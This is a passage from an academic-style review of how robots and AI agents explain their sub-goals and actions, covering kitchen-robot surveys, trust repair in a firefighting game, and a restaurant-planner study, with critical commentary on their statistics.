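*ReflAct* (2025) describes an agent's action as heavily influenced by the thought written before it, and traces some failures to thoughts that look only one step ahead. But a statement can influence the next action without reliably predicting later ones. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then act freely on web, coding and household tasks. They counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in the stated order, even if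 it took other actions in between. Agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the task, and longer plans were usually kept less often.

An agent that breaks its stated plan may have stated it truthfully and then changed course for a good reason, such as finding a door locked. But an explanation that quotes the initial plan may be out of date by the time someone asks about an action. Oota and colleagues also tested a design in which one part of the system hands each sub-goal to a separate worker. The sub-goal is then an explicit input again, much as in a goal-conditioned policy, and the system has a definite record of what the worker was told to do.

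*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) looks for sub-goals inside the language model itself, as it writes a program in several steps. From a small set of the model's internal components, the researchers could usually produce a correct description of the next step shortly before the model began to write it. When they transplanted the same internal signal into the model while it worked on a program in another programming language, it usually carried out that step there. This could eventually make it possible to check an agent's stated sub-goals without relying on its own account. In the main experiments, though, the prompt listed the steps, so the model had little occasion to state one sub-goal and pursue another.

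## A kitchen robot that opens the dishwasher first

A BDI agent's program contains its sub-goals, so nobody has to infer them. Its designers still have to decide when the agent should mention them and what else a user needs to hear. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people about both questions in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, using household scenes like this one.

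A user asks a robot to clear the used cups from the kitchen table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to start there. Instead it drives to the dishwasher and opens it first, because it cannot open the dishwasher while holding anything.

The taxi passenger didn't know that the taxi had somebody else to collect. The robot's user chose the overall goal, but doesn't know that the robot's current sub-goal is to open the dishwasher door, or why that has to come before the cups.

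### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

Wang and colleagues recruited 33 students, researchers and faculty members from several academic institutions. Their online questionnaire described six kitchen scenes, each with an action people would probably find unexpected. Every participant answered questions about at least three of them. For each scene, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself.

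Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% interval 1.93 to 5.62). If we assume that the ratings went into the published equation as the numbers 1 to 5, people who were not at all surprised had about a 42% chance of wanting an explanation. The chance rises to 71% with mild surprise, a rating of 2, and to 89% at a rating of 3.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression appears to treat all 120 responses as independent although each person gave several. Participants also rated their surprise shortly before they said whether they wanted an explanation, which may have strengthened the link between the two answers. Every scene contained an odd action, so the survey can't show how often people want explanations of routine ones.

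In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something. They rated an explanation of why the robot acted as it did among the two best responses in every type of situation except normal, successful behaviour. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) reports that people want to fix the robot after a failure, but want to know how it reaches its decisions after a surprise.

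A robot that could answer only why-questions would leave most questions unanswered. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want a robot to be able to answer. Of these, 9.8% were why-questions, and only 23 asked why the robot had done things in a particular order, which is what puzzles the user in the dishwasher scene. Participants rated why-questions second-lowest in importance among the twelve categories. They cared most about how the robot would handle possible problems, such as dropping a piece of clothing.

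This is very different from Krarup and colleagues' study of plans, where about nine in ten questions were contrastive why-questions. Some of the difference may come from the household videos, most of which were demonstrations of robots doing their jobs and so gave people little to be surprised by.

### Six explanations of the same action

Participants in the kitchen survey also rated six explanations for each scene, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). The table gives the wording for the dishwasher scene, partly paraphrased, and the mean ratings across all scenes.

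| Kind of explanation | Wording for the dishwasher scene | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | "The dishwasher is closed; I cannot open the dishwasher while holding items", and I am opening it now. | 4.38 |
| Key factors plus a redundant action | The same, followed by "I will go to the table and pick up cups next." | 4.06 |
| Beliefs | "There are used cups on the table; the dishwasher is closed", that is where used cups go, and I can't open it with things in my hands. | 3.88 |
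| Intentions | "My goals: opening the dishwasher; putting the used cups into the dishwasher", then shutting the door and starting the machine. | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | "My task is to put used cups into the dishwasher." | 1.59 |
| Single action | "I am opening the dishwasher now." | 1.53 |

In this scene, the three highest-rated explanations all mention that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full, and the other three leave this out. Only this fact explains why the robot had to open the dishwasher before turning to the table.

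Wang and colleagues conclude that people want a concise explanation that gives the intention behind the confusing action and the circumstances that mattered. The ratings support including the circumstances better than they support including the intention. The winning explanation ends with "I am opening it now", which is a sub-goal if the user was wondering why the robot drove to the dishwasher. But participants were answering a question about why the robot had opened the dishwasher first, and the phrase only repeats that action. No option gave the circumstances alone, so we can't tell from the survey whether the phrase added anything.

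The evidence for leaving out redundant actions is weak too. Adding the plan to fetch the cups lowered the mean rating by 0.32, and Wang and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Participants rated all six explanations together, so they could see that one was a longer version of another. A user in a real kitchen would hear only one explanation, and might be glad to know that the robot still planned to fetch the cups.

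A larger limitation is that the survey measured only how useful people thought the explanations were, not whether they could predict the robot's next move or whether they trusted it. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, hypothesise that how well people understand a robot can differ from how well they say they do, and the Ms. Pacman experiment found such a gap. The kitchen survey's participants were also all from academia, and 70% were between 25 and 34.

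Participants also wrote down why they thought the robot had acted as it did. The paper doesn't report their answers, which could show which sub-goal people assume when a robot surprises them.

### Goals that the user already knows

The explanation that named the high-level goal told the user nothing new, because the user had set that goal a moment earlier. Its rating of 1.59 therefore doesn't show that there is little point in naming goals. It did about as badly as "I am opening the dishwasher now", which describes what the user had just seen.

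The list of intentions is a better test because it includes the sub-goal the user had missed. It scored 1.75 points higher than the high-level goal. It still doesn't explain the order of the steps, and half of it is about what the robot will do later, which may be why it came fourth.

A larger survey from 2024 points the same way. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck had 468 people in the UK rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. The explanations came from a goal tree with "To meet the user's need" at the top, so the goals they named were sub-goals. In one example, the robot prepares a meal because it is close to a usual mealtime, not because anyone has ordered one. Each participant rated seven explanations of each kind from 1 to 7, so the total for each kind could range from 7 to 49.

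| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief only | 38 |
| Goal only | 36 |
| The action restated | 20 |

In this survey, stating only a goal did far better than restating the action and not significantly worse than stating a belief. The result most likely differs from the kitchen survey's because these participants hadn't chosen the goals themselves. The actions were also ordinary chores rather than surprises, so the two surveys aren't a controlled comparison.

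They do agree that a goal is more useful together with the circumstance that made it relevant. If the robot says only "I want to get the dishwasher open", a listener may wonder why it wants that now, which its full hands would explain. Kopecka and colleagues found that 64% of participants rated the combination of goal and belief at least as highly as every other kind of explanation.

### Two algorithms for the robot

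Wang and colleagues used their results to design two algorithms for BDI robots, one of which determines when the robot should explain an action. For each action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects to follow it. A programmer can fill these sets in advance with common pairs, such as opening a door and then going through it. When the robot adopts a plan, the algorithm checks whether each step is in the previous step's set. If it isn't, the algorithm marks the step for explanation and adds it to that set. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. Each user can have separate sets, because the person who gave the order knows more than someone who walks in later.

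This very simple model of a user assumes that people expect whatever they have seen once, and it keeps no record of why it happened. Suppose the robot has already explained why it opens a closed dishwasher before fetching the cups. A week later, a faulty sensor sends it to a dishwasher that is already open. The user has good reason to be surprised, but the robot offers no explanation because the pair of actions is already in the set.

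The pseudocode also compares only steps within a single plan, so it never checks a plan's first step. If driving to the dishwasher is the first step of the plan for opening it, the algorithm would miss the action that puzzled the user.

The other algorithm decides what the explanation contains:

1. Collect the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the plans above it in the hierarchy.
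2. Go forward through the current plan, starting from the surprising action, to the first action that will change one of those conditions.
3. Report the conditions and the actions up to that point.

In Wang and colleagues' example, the surprising action is the robot driving to the dishwasher. The relevant condition is that the dishwasher door is closed. The algorithm finds the sub-goal by looking for the step that will change this condition, which is opening the door. In plain English, the explanation would be "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it."

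However, this explanation doesn't mention that the robot needs free hands to open the door. The robot would have to open the closed door at some point even if it fetched the cups first, so the closed door doesn't explain the order. In the formal model, the need for free hands would naturally be a precondition of the door-opening action, but the algorithm collects only the conditions attached to plans. Unless a programmer also wrote this need as a condition of a plan, the explanation would omit the fact that distinguished the three best-rated explanations of this scene.

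The algorithm also has no foil, so it reports conditions from every level of the hierarchy, whether or not they are relevant to what the user expected. In a deep hierarchy, the result could resemble the long list of beliefs that scored 3.88. Winikoff's method could shorten the list if the robot knew which action the user had expected, and the sets of expected successors could help identify that action. If the user expects the robot to go to the table after receiving the order, going to the table is a good guess at the foil. Wang and colleagues don't use the sets in this way.

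The researchers built a prototype in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, and ran it in a simulated household. They report no test of the prototype's explanations with users. The survey participants rated explanations that the researchers had written for the questionnaire. Trials on real robots are left to future work.

### Adding a counterfactual to the kitchen scene

None of the six explanations for the dishwasher scene stated what the robot would have done under another sub-goal. These invented versions show how such a statement might read:

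- **Without the circumstance:** "I am getting the dishwasher open. If I had been collecting the cups, I would have gone to the table."
- **With the circumstance:** "I am getting the dishwasher open first because I can't open it with cups in my hands. If I had been collecting the cups, I would have gone to the table."

The shorter version would reassure a user who feared that the robot had misheard the order or couldn't find the table, but they would still wonder why it wasn't already collecting the cups. The longer version explains that too, though the explanation is in its first sentence. This user had expected the robot to go to the table for the cups, so the counterfactual mostly confirms what they already believed. It could be more useful when the user doubts the robot's abilities.

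A world counterfactual would be more informative here, because the user could learn from it what to expect on another day: "If the dishwasher had been open, I would have gone to the table first." One could check whether people understood the explanation by describing a kitchen where the dishwasher is already open and asking where the robot will go. People who knew about the robot's hands should answer correctly, but those who learned only that it deals with the dishwasher first might not. If the sub-goal counterfactual helped people understand the robot, those who read it should do better on questions like this than those who read only the circumstance.

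People seldom mention alternatives when they imagine a robot's explanation. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people how they would expect a household robot to explain its chores. Most of the 1,800 answers referred to something the robot had perceived, wanted or known, such as an empty fridge. Only two named another action the robot could have taken, one of which was using the tumble dryer instead of hanging up the washing. But the chores were ordinary and the question was only why the robot had done them, so people had little reason to think of an alternative. Kopecka and Such also caution that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they would prefer or find most useful.

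## A firefighting robot that declines to help at once

The dishwasher robot surprised its user while carrying out an order. A robot that refuses a request strains trust more, because the person may start to doubt its commitment to the team as well as its competence. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies such a refusal in a game. The player's robot teammate is busy helping someone else, much as the taxi was, and gives only half the players that reason. The robot names its sub-goal but not what it would have done under a different one, so the experiment tests only the first part of the complete explanation.

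The idea grew out of an earlier experiment with real robots. In December 2023, 22 people searched a space of about 200 square metres with two rovers, as if inspecting it after a fire (Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues, 2024, *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*). During the search, the robots stopped responding because of a staged communications outage. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) quotes a participant who had waited in vain for help from a robot that gave no reason for its absence: "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

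### The game and the two messages

The player searches a burning building and puts out fires. Half of the firefighting tasks need only the player, and the other half also need the robot. The robot searches the building along a fixed route when the player hasn't called it, and is sometimes out of sight. A short training session beforehand shows players what the robot can do.

Halfway through the game, the player calls the robot to a shared task and it doesn't come. In one group, it sends the message "I'm busy." In the other, it replies that it can't come right now and adds, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first." In both groups it is helping a computer-controlled character get out, but the players never find this out for themselves. The robot becomes available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game is the same for everyone.

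There were 38 players, 19 in each group. Fourteen took part in person and 24 online. Nine times during the roughly 20-minute game, a screen asked them how much they trusted the robot now, on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings at the three most important points:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Must help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

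Trust fell whether or not players heard the reason, by 3.21 points with it and 3.85 without it. But players who heard the reason regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. The two groups' final ratings differed significantly (p = 0.026). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen player who heard the reason would give a higher final rating than one who didn't about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

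Webb and colleagues suggest that players first reacted emotionally to being turned down and only later considered the reason. The word "first" in the robot's message also implied that it would help afterwards, and it did so half a minute later. Players who read "I'm busy" were given no such promise. Some of the extra recovery may therefore come from the robot keeping its promise, which it could have made without naming its sub-goal.

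### How much the results can support

Webb and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test both to compare final ratings and to compare ratings over time. The test assumes that the two sets of ratings come from different people. This is true of the final ratings, which come from two separate groups, but not of the comparisons over time, where each player appears in both sets. A paired test, which looks at how much each player changed, would have been appropriate there.

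Ignoring the pairing hardly matters for the drop after the refusal, which is too large to be in doubt. It matters more where Webb and colleagues found no significant change, because it usually makes a real change harder to detect. For example, they report that in the group given the reason, trust did not differ significantly between the fourth and ninth ratings (p = 0.86). That conclusion is probably safe, since the averages are only 0.06 apart.

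The results of the trust questionnaire are more doubtful. Players answered its 20 questions before and after the game. The average score fell by 6.35 points, from 70.59 to 64.24, in the group not given the reason (p = 0.047) and by 5.79 points, from 72.20 to 66.41, in the group given it (p = 0.090). Only the first fall was significant, by a narrow margin. Webb and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the explanation helped.

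But the two falls are almost the same size. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the groups differ. That requires comparing the two falls directly, and a gap of 0.56 points is very unlikely to be significant with 19 people per group. With a paired test, both falls might have been significant.

The timing of the questionnaire is also a problem, because players first filled it in before the training session, when they had not yet met the robot. The falls in their scores therefore reflect everything that happened between then and the end of the game, not just the refusal.

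Ratings on two individual items, the robot's integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, rose in the group that heard the reason and fell in the other. This pattern makes sense, since a refusal would be expected to damage those qualities. However, Webb and colleagues report no significance tests for single items, and among more than 20 items a few would probably diverge by chance.

The main remaining evidence is the final rating, a single comparison among 38 people. That rating measures only trust. The game could not measure reliance, because players had to use the robot for the shared fires however they felt about it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, and Webb and Hunt plan experiments in which people choose whether to delegate a task to the robot or do it themselves.

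Such a choice could give a different result. TU Dortmund describes a 2026 experiment in which 261 people interacted with conversational AI agents after a simulated failure. Explanations and more human-like ways of making amends restored people's stated trust about equally, but people who received explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the agent.

### What else differed between the messages

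The message that gives a reason is 18 words long, while "I'm busy" is two. The longer message is also more polite, and few people would object to its reason. Any of these differences could have helped trust recover. "I'm busy" is also curt enough to have slowed the recovery by itself, so a polite refusal with no reason would have been a more neutral comparison.

The most serious of these problems is probably that the robot's reason carries moral weight. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments with 3,596 people in total. It distinguishes explanations, which give the reason for an action, from justifications, which also state the norm or value that the action upheld. Justifications did more to restore trust, even among people who thought the robot had acted wrongly. "I need to help someone evacuate" names a sub-goal,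 but anyone who reads it will also infer the norm that lives come before property. "I need to refill my water tank" names a sub-goal without suggesting that norm, so it might have improved people's view of the robot much less.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) suggests that naming a priority can even reduce one kind of trust. In the experiment, 44 students went on two simulated military missions with a virtual guide, a soldier for half of them and a four-legged robot for the rest. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. The guide then explained on one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

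Participants rated the guide from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Benevolence here means having the participant's interests at heart.

| Quality | Before and after hearing of the weak sensor | Before and after hearing of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Integrity | 3.0 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.2 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 → 3.8 | 3.2 → 2.7 |

The guide's choice is the closer match to the firefighting robot's refusal, since both agents put another aim ahead of the person they were working with. But the guide exposed its partner to danger to save time, while the robot made its partner wait so it could help somebody in danger. The contrast suggests that people respond to the priority an explanation reveals, and that they forgive the agent more readily if they would have made the same choice. Participants responded the same way whether the guide was a soldier or a robot.

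Kox and colleagues point out that a loss of trust can be useful here. People who learn that their guide puts speed before their safety have good reason to trust it less. But every group in the experiment received an explanation, so it can't show how much the ratings would have changed with time alone.

*Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations* (Bai and Chen, 2024) compared reasons more directly. According to Webb and colleagues' summary, the robot departed from a person's directions in a navigation task, then blamed external factors, its own ability or its own integrity, or gave no explanation. Blaming external factors repaired trust best, and blaming integrity repaired it least. The evacuation message could count as an external or an integrity explanation, because the emergency was outside the robot's control but the robot still decided that the player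 could wait. Players might have been slower to forgive the robot if it had expressed the same priority as "I decided that your fire was less urgent".

Webb and Hunt argue that when a robot has to choose between its assigned task and helping to evacuate a civilian, it should ideally pass the choice to a human teammate. The robot in the game made the choice alone and told players afterwards, except in one group, where it didn't tell them.

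### Reasons that nobody can check

The evacuation message was true, but the players had no other evidence for it. If the robot had been stuck behind a door and sent the same message, their trust would presumably have recovered just as much. The experiment therefore shows that giving a reason can restore trust, but not that it helps people tell a good teammate from a bad one.

People can still judge whether a reason is plausible. Vonasch reports an experiment in which a robot or a human offered people a cookie and two dollars, and explained the offer by saying they had eaten cookies with friends. People found this explanation implausible from the robot, so they trusted it less. Evacuating a burning building is a very plausible reason, so it would be hard to detect if the robot gave it falsely.

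*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a message keeps trust high. In each of 60 rounds, people could let a hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by hand. The robot failed in a quarter of its solo deliveries. After each failure, it sent one of four kinds of message. The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low and can change after each round. They estimated the chances of a change from people's choices, so the model describes reliance more directly than a rating does.

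| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denial of any mistake | 0.88 | 0 |

Short explanations preserved trust better than long ones, but only long explanations and apologies ever repaired it. The long explanations also mentioned that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it, which may matter more than their length. Most of the explanations described faults, such as a dirty camera lens. The closest to a sub-goal was a short explanation that the robot had needed to recharge early.

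The estimates are rough because they come from 16 people. Even if these people had let the robot deliver alone in every round, there would have been only about 240 failures to divide among the four messages. There was also no condition without a message. A successful delivery turned low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.21, about twice the probability for the best message after a failure. Similarly, players in the firefighting game who heard only "I'm busy" still regained half their lost trust once the robot was working with them again.

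People earned 50 points when the robot made a delivery alone, lost 100 when it failed, and always earned 30 when they steered it by hand. With a success rate of 75%, letting the robot go alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering by hand. Unless people valued the saved effort highly, they were right not to rely on the robot, and any message that kept their trust high made them worse off.

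The denials, which blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient, preserved trust best. That agrees with Bai and Chen's result for external reasons. Designers may be tempted to use denials, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against untrue ones. Denials may also become less effective when repeated. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) summarises earlier experiments with a simulated warehouse robot that let people down three times. Denials were consistently the least effective response, and no response fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Webb and colleagues tested a single refusal, so we don't know whether the evacuation message would work a third time.

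### Testing the counterfactual by itself

No experiment described so far has shown what a sub-goal counterfactual adds once people know the sub-goal. The firefighting game could be adapted to test this. The most obvious clause to add to the robot's message, "If nobody needed to evacuate, I would come to you now," is a world counterfactual and adds little to the reason itself. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for smart homes, similarly found that causal and counterfactual explanations differed only in their wording in scenes where the user could change nothing.

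A better clause would state something that the sub-goal doesn't imply, such as the route the robot would have taken. The experiment could then use four messages, all beginning "I can't come to you right now" and continuing as follows:

| Group | Second sentence | Third sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Your message reached me a few seconds ago. | The building has two staircases, and the north one is still open. |
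| Sub-goal only | I am taking someone to the east exit. | The building has two staircases, and the north one is still open. |
| Counterfactual only | Your message reached me a few seconds ago. | If I were fighting your fire, I would take the north stairs. |
| Both | I am taking someone to the east exit. | If I were fighting your fire, I would take the north stairs. |

The messages all have the same number of words and a similar tone, and none includes a promise to return. All players also learn about the north stairs, so the main information the counterfactual sentence adds over its replacement is what the robot would do. The most important comparison is between the last two rows of sub-goal messages, "sub-goal only" and "both". To separate the sub-goal from its moral weight, half the players in each of these groups could have a robot whose sub-goal is to refill its water tank at the east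 exit rather than to rescue someone.

The counterfactual also has to be true. Webb and colleagues' robot follows a fixed route, so there is no fact about which stairs it would have taken under another sub-goal. The experimenters would need a robot with a goal-conditioned policy to confirm each route with a rerun, as with the taxi.

The game would then need to give players a way to use what they had learned. It could show them the robot's sub-goal on a new floor and have them predict which way it will go. It could also let them choose between calling the robot and tackling a fire alone. The robot should clearly be the better choice for some fires and the worse one for others. In some games, the stated reason should be false because the robot is actually stuck behind a door, and a later camera picture should reveal this. A good explanation would help players rely on the working robot without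 making them more forgiving of the broken one.

Part of this design has a precedent. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to no explanation, a list of the most important inputs, or one of two kinds of counterfactual, and let them choose whether they or the AI would estimate a house price. Compared with no explanation, only the counterfactuals that gave a range of values rather than a single value improved both understanding and trust, as measured by that choice. Those counterfactuals changed the inputs to a prediction rather than an agent's sub-goal, but the result suggests that wording can determine whether a counterfactual helps.

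The experiment would need many more players than the original. Final trust differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between Webb and colleagues' groups, if the ratings were roughly normally distributed, and one extra clause would probably have a smaller effect. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would require about 100 players in each of the two groups the experimenters most want to compare. They should also compare how much each player's trust changed, and continue the game long enough after the refusal to see whether trust among players who heard "I'm busy" eventually catches up.

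## A restaurant adviser that is sometimes wrong

In the firefighting game, players had to use the robot for shared fires whether or not they trusted it. People can ignore a planner's advice, so experimenters can observe whether an explanation leads them to accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, preprint 2022, published 2023) tested this with a computer game set in a restaurant kitchen. Later experiments on related questions have been less encouraging.

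The player is a chef who has to prepare several meals and deliver each on time. A planner recommends the next action, and the player decides whether to follow it. The explanation adds the sub-goal that the action would serve, so it concerns an action the player might take rather than one the agent has already taken.

### Causal links and sub-goals

Das and colleagues compared their explanations with causal-link chains, a method that Bastian Seegebarth and colleagues published in 2012. Two actions have a causal link if an effect of one is a precondition of the other. The method explains an action by following the links from it to the later actions it makes possible.

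In an invented example, the player has to deliver sushi by time 25, soup by time 40 and a chicken quesadilla by time 60. The rice for the sushi is still uncooked.

| Kind of advice | Wording |
|---|---|
| Action only | Fill a pot with water. |
| Action with a causal-link chain | Fill a pot with water, so that you can boil it, so that you can add the rice. |
| Action with its sub-goal | Fill a pot with water, to make the sushi. |

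The chain describes only individual steps, so the player has to work out which meal they lead to. Das and colleagues argue that sub-goals keep explanations at a more consistent level of abstraction when the task is complex. Any planner that works in levels could produce such explanations, though in this study the researchers defined the sub-goals in advance.

### Five games with Manager Molly

The researchers recruited 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded those who made no effort to play. This left 105, with 15 in each of seven groups. One group played without advice. The other six received one of the three kinds of advice in the table, from either a perfect adviser or a faulty one. Everyone played five games:

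| Phase | Meals | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Practice (two games) | A burrito, then a BLT sandwich and a hot dog | According to the group |
| Advised play (two games, in random order) | Italian: salad, pasta and a veggie burger. Asian: chicken quesadilla, soup and sushi | According to the group |
| Final test (one game) | Teriyaki salmon, steak and potatoes, and chili | None |

The final test simulated a breakdown in which the adviser suddenly becomes unavailable.

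The advice came from a character called Manager Molly, and players were told beforehand that she might make poor suggestions. For the groups with a faulty adviser, the software corrupted about 15% of the recommendations. A poor recommendation was any action outside the optimal plan, so following one might do no more than waste time. The researchers chose an accuracy of 85% because earlier advice systems had been 75% to 95% accurate.

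They recorded the share of good recommendations that players followed and the share of poor ones that they avoided. Both matter for appropriate reliance. The researchers also calculated how late the meals were:

plan cost = sum over all meals of (time delivered − time due)

If the sushi, soup and quesadilla in the example went out at times 28, 40 and 66, the cost would be 3 + 0 + 6 = 9.

### What the players did with poor advice

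Among the groups with a faulty adviser, players followed good recommendations about equally often whichever kind of advice they received. But in the Asian game, players who heard the sub-goal avoided significantly more poor recommendations than players who heard only the action (t(42) = 2.80, p < 0.05) or a causal-link chain (t(42) = 2.95, p < 0.05). With 15 people per group, both differences are about one standard deviation, which is large. Das and colleagues report no significant difference in the Italian game.

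This is the best evidence in the study that sub-goals improve reliance. If the explanations had only made players more suspicious, players would have rejected more of the good advice too. But groups of 15 are too small to rule out a moderate increase in such rejections. Poor recommendations were also rare. A game with 40 recommendations would include about six, so a single decision could change a player's score for avoiding them by 17 percentage points.

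The results for plan cost are harder to interpret. In both advised games, players who heard sub-goals from the perfect adviser had the lowest cost. Their cost was significantly lower than that of players with no adviser (p < 0.05 in the Italian game and p < 0.01 in the Asian one) and players who heard causal-link chains from the faulty adviser (p < 0.01 and p < 0.05, respectively). In the Asian game, it was also significantly lower than that of players who heard only actions from the faulty adviser. Das and colleagues conclude that naming sub-goals improved performance, but none of these tests compares groups with equally good advisers, so the difference could come entirely from the better advice.

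In the final test, when nobody had an adviser, the two groups that had heard sub-goals had the lowest costs. One significant difference was between the groups that had used the same faulty adviser with and without sub-goals (t(67) = 2.87, p < 0.05). This suggests that the explanations taught people something about the task. Das and colleagues found the result particularly surprising because all the players had received the same instructions and were already on their fifth game.

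The reported statistics don't match the design. Seven groups of 15 should give 98 degrees of freedom, not 67. The researchers used a Tukey test, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more groups to compare. With seven groups, t would have to be about 3.04 to be significant, so the reported 2.87 falls short, though it would be just enough with five groups. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy in the results section, so the evidence that the explanations work as training is tentative.

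In a separate test of preferences, 20 people watched 25 short videos of the chef's actions and chose the kind of advice that best helped them understand the next action. They chose sub-goals more often than causal-link chains (p < 0.01) or the action alone (p < 0.001). They also preferred causal-link chains to the action alone (p < 0.01), although the chains had not helped players avoid poor advice. All the actions in the videos were good, so the preferences don't show which explanation people would want when the adviser is wrong.

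Unlike Winikoff's experiment, the restaurant study did not measure stated trust.

### Checking a recommendation against its sub-goal

Das and colleagues expected sub-goals to help because people naturally divide long tasks into smaller ones. A named sub-goal also lets the player check whether the action serves it and whether it is a sensible next step. The experiment did not test this mechanism directly, but the invented kitchen shows how it could work.

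Suppose Molly recommends filling a pot with water to make the sushi. The rice needs boiling water, and the sushi is due first, so the player should accept.

Now suppose at the same moment she recommends cutting up the chicken to make the quesadilla. The chicken belongs in the quesadilla, but the sushi is due at 25 and the quesadilla at 60. The player can see that this is the wrong meal to work on and reject the advice. Someone who heard only "Cut up the chicken" might have assumed it was for the soup. "Cut up the chicken, so that you can cook it" would not have corrected that assumption, because it is true of either meal. Participants in the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues had the same difficulty with descriptions of an agent's next action.

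The effort of checking may also matter. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if the explanations made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Following a chain of steps to find out which meal it leads to takes longer than comparing the name of a meal with a list of delivery times, which could be why the causal-link chains didn't help.

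The explanation always names a sub-goal that the recommended action would contribute to. If the software does this correctly, players will rarely find an action that doesn't fit its sub-goal, so they will mostly catch poor advice by noticing that the sub-goal is wrong for the moment.

### Poor advice that passes the check

A bad action can serve a good sub-goal. Suppose Molly recommends washing a dirty pot to make the sushi when a clean pot is next to it. The rice needs a pot and the sushi is the right meal to work on, so the explanation gives the player no reason to object. To reject the advice, they would have to think of using the clean pot. Das and colleagues don't report separate results for untimely sub-goals and inefficient actions, so players may have caught mainly one kind of mistake.

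Plans written by language models raise the same difficulty. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model. It first wrote a plan with main steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise its execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

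Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. Their answer counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that experts had rated 5, the top score, or distrusted one rated lower. A plan rated 4 covered everything the user had asked for but had missing or incorrect details, such as a wrong amount of money. Someone who checked only whether the main steps made sense would find nothing wrong with it.

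Involving people helped fix imperfect plans and mistakes in carrying them out, but it did not make people's trust in the agent better calibrated. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse. All participants used an agent that planned in steps, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have judged it better or worse without a plan.

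*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), an exploratory study, describes a similar problem. Letting a language model refine its plan seemed to raise people's trust, but it did not help them judge whether the plan was correct. The same model produced the refined plan, so trust could grow without the model getting better at planning.

Users also can't judge some sub-goals. The game was new to all the players, but they knew what sushi and soup were and had delivery times to go by. A trainee in a chemical plant who reads "Open valve 4, to equalise the pressure" may not know whether the pressure needs equalising. The trainee then can't use the sub-goal to check the advice, but it may still make the advice sound more competent.

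Partial knowledge can lead people to reject good advice. If the chicken has to marinate for a long time, the player should start the quesadilla before the sushi, even though the quesadilla is due last. A player who looks only at the delivery times would reject the right recommendation. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations still need testing in tasks where goals depend on one another. All these checks also assume that the stated sub-goal is the one the planner is pursuing.

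### A teammate that announces its next task

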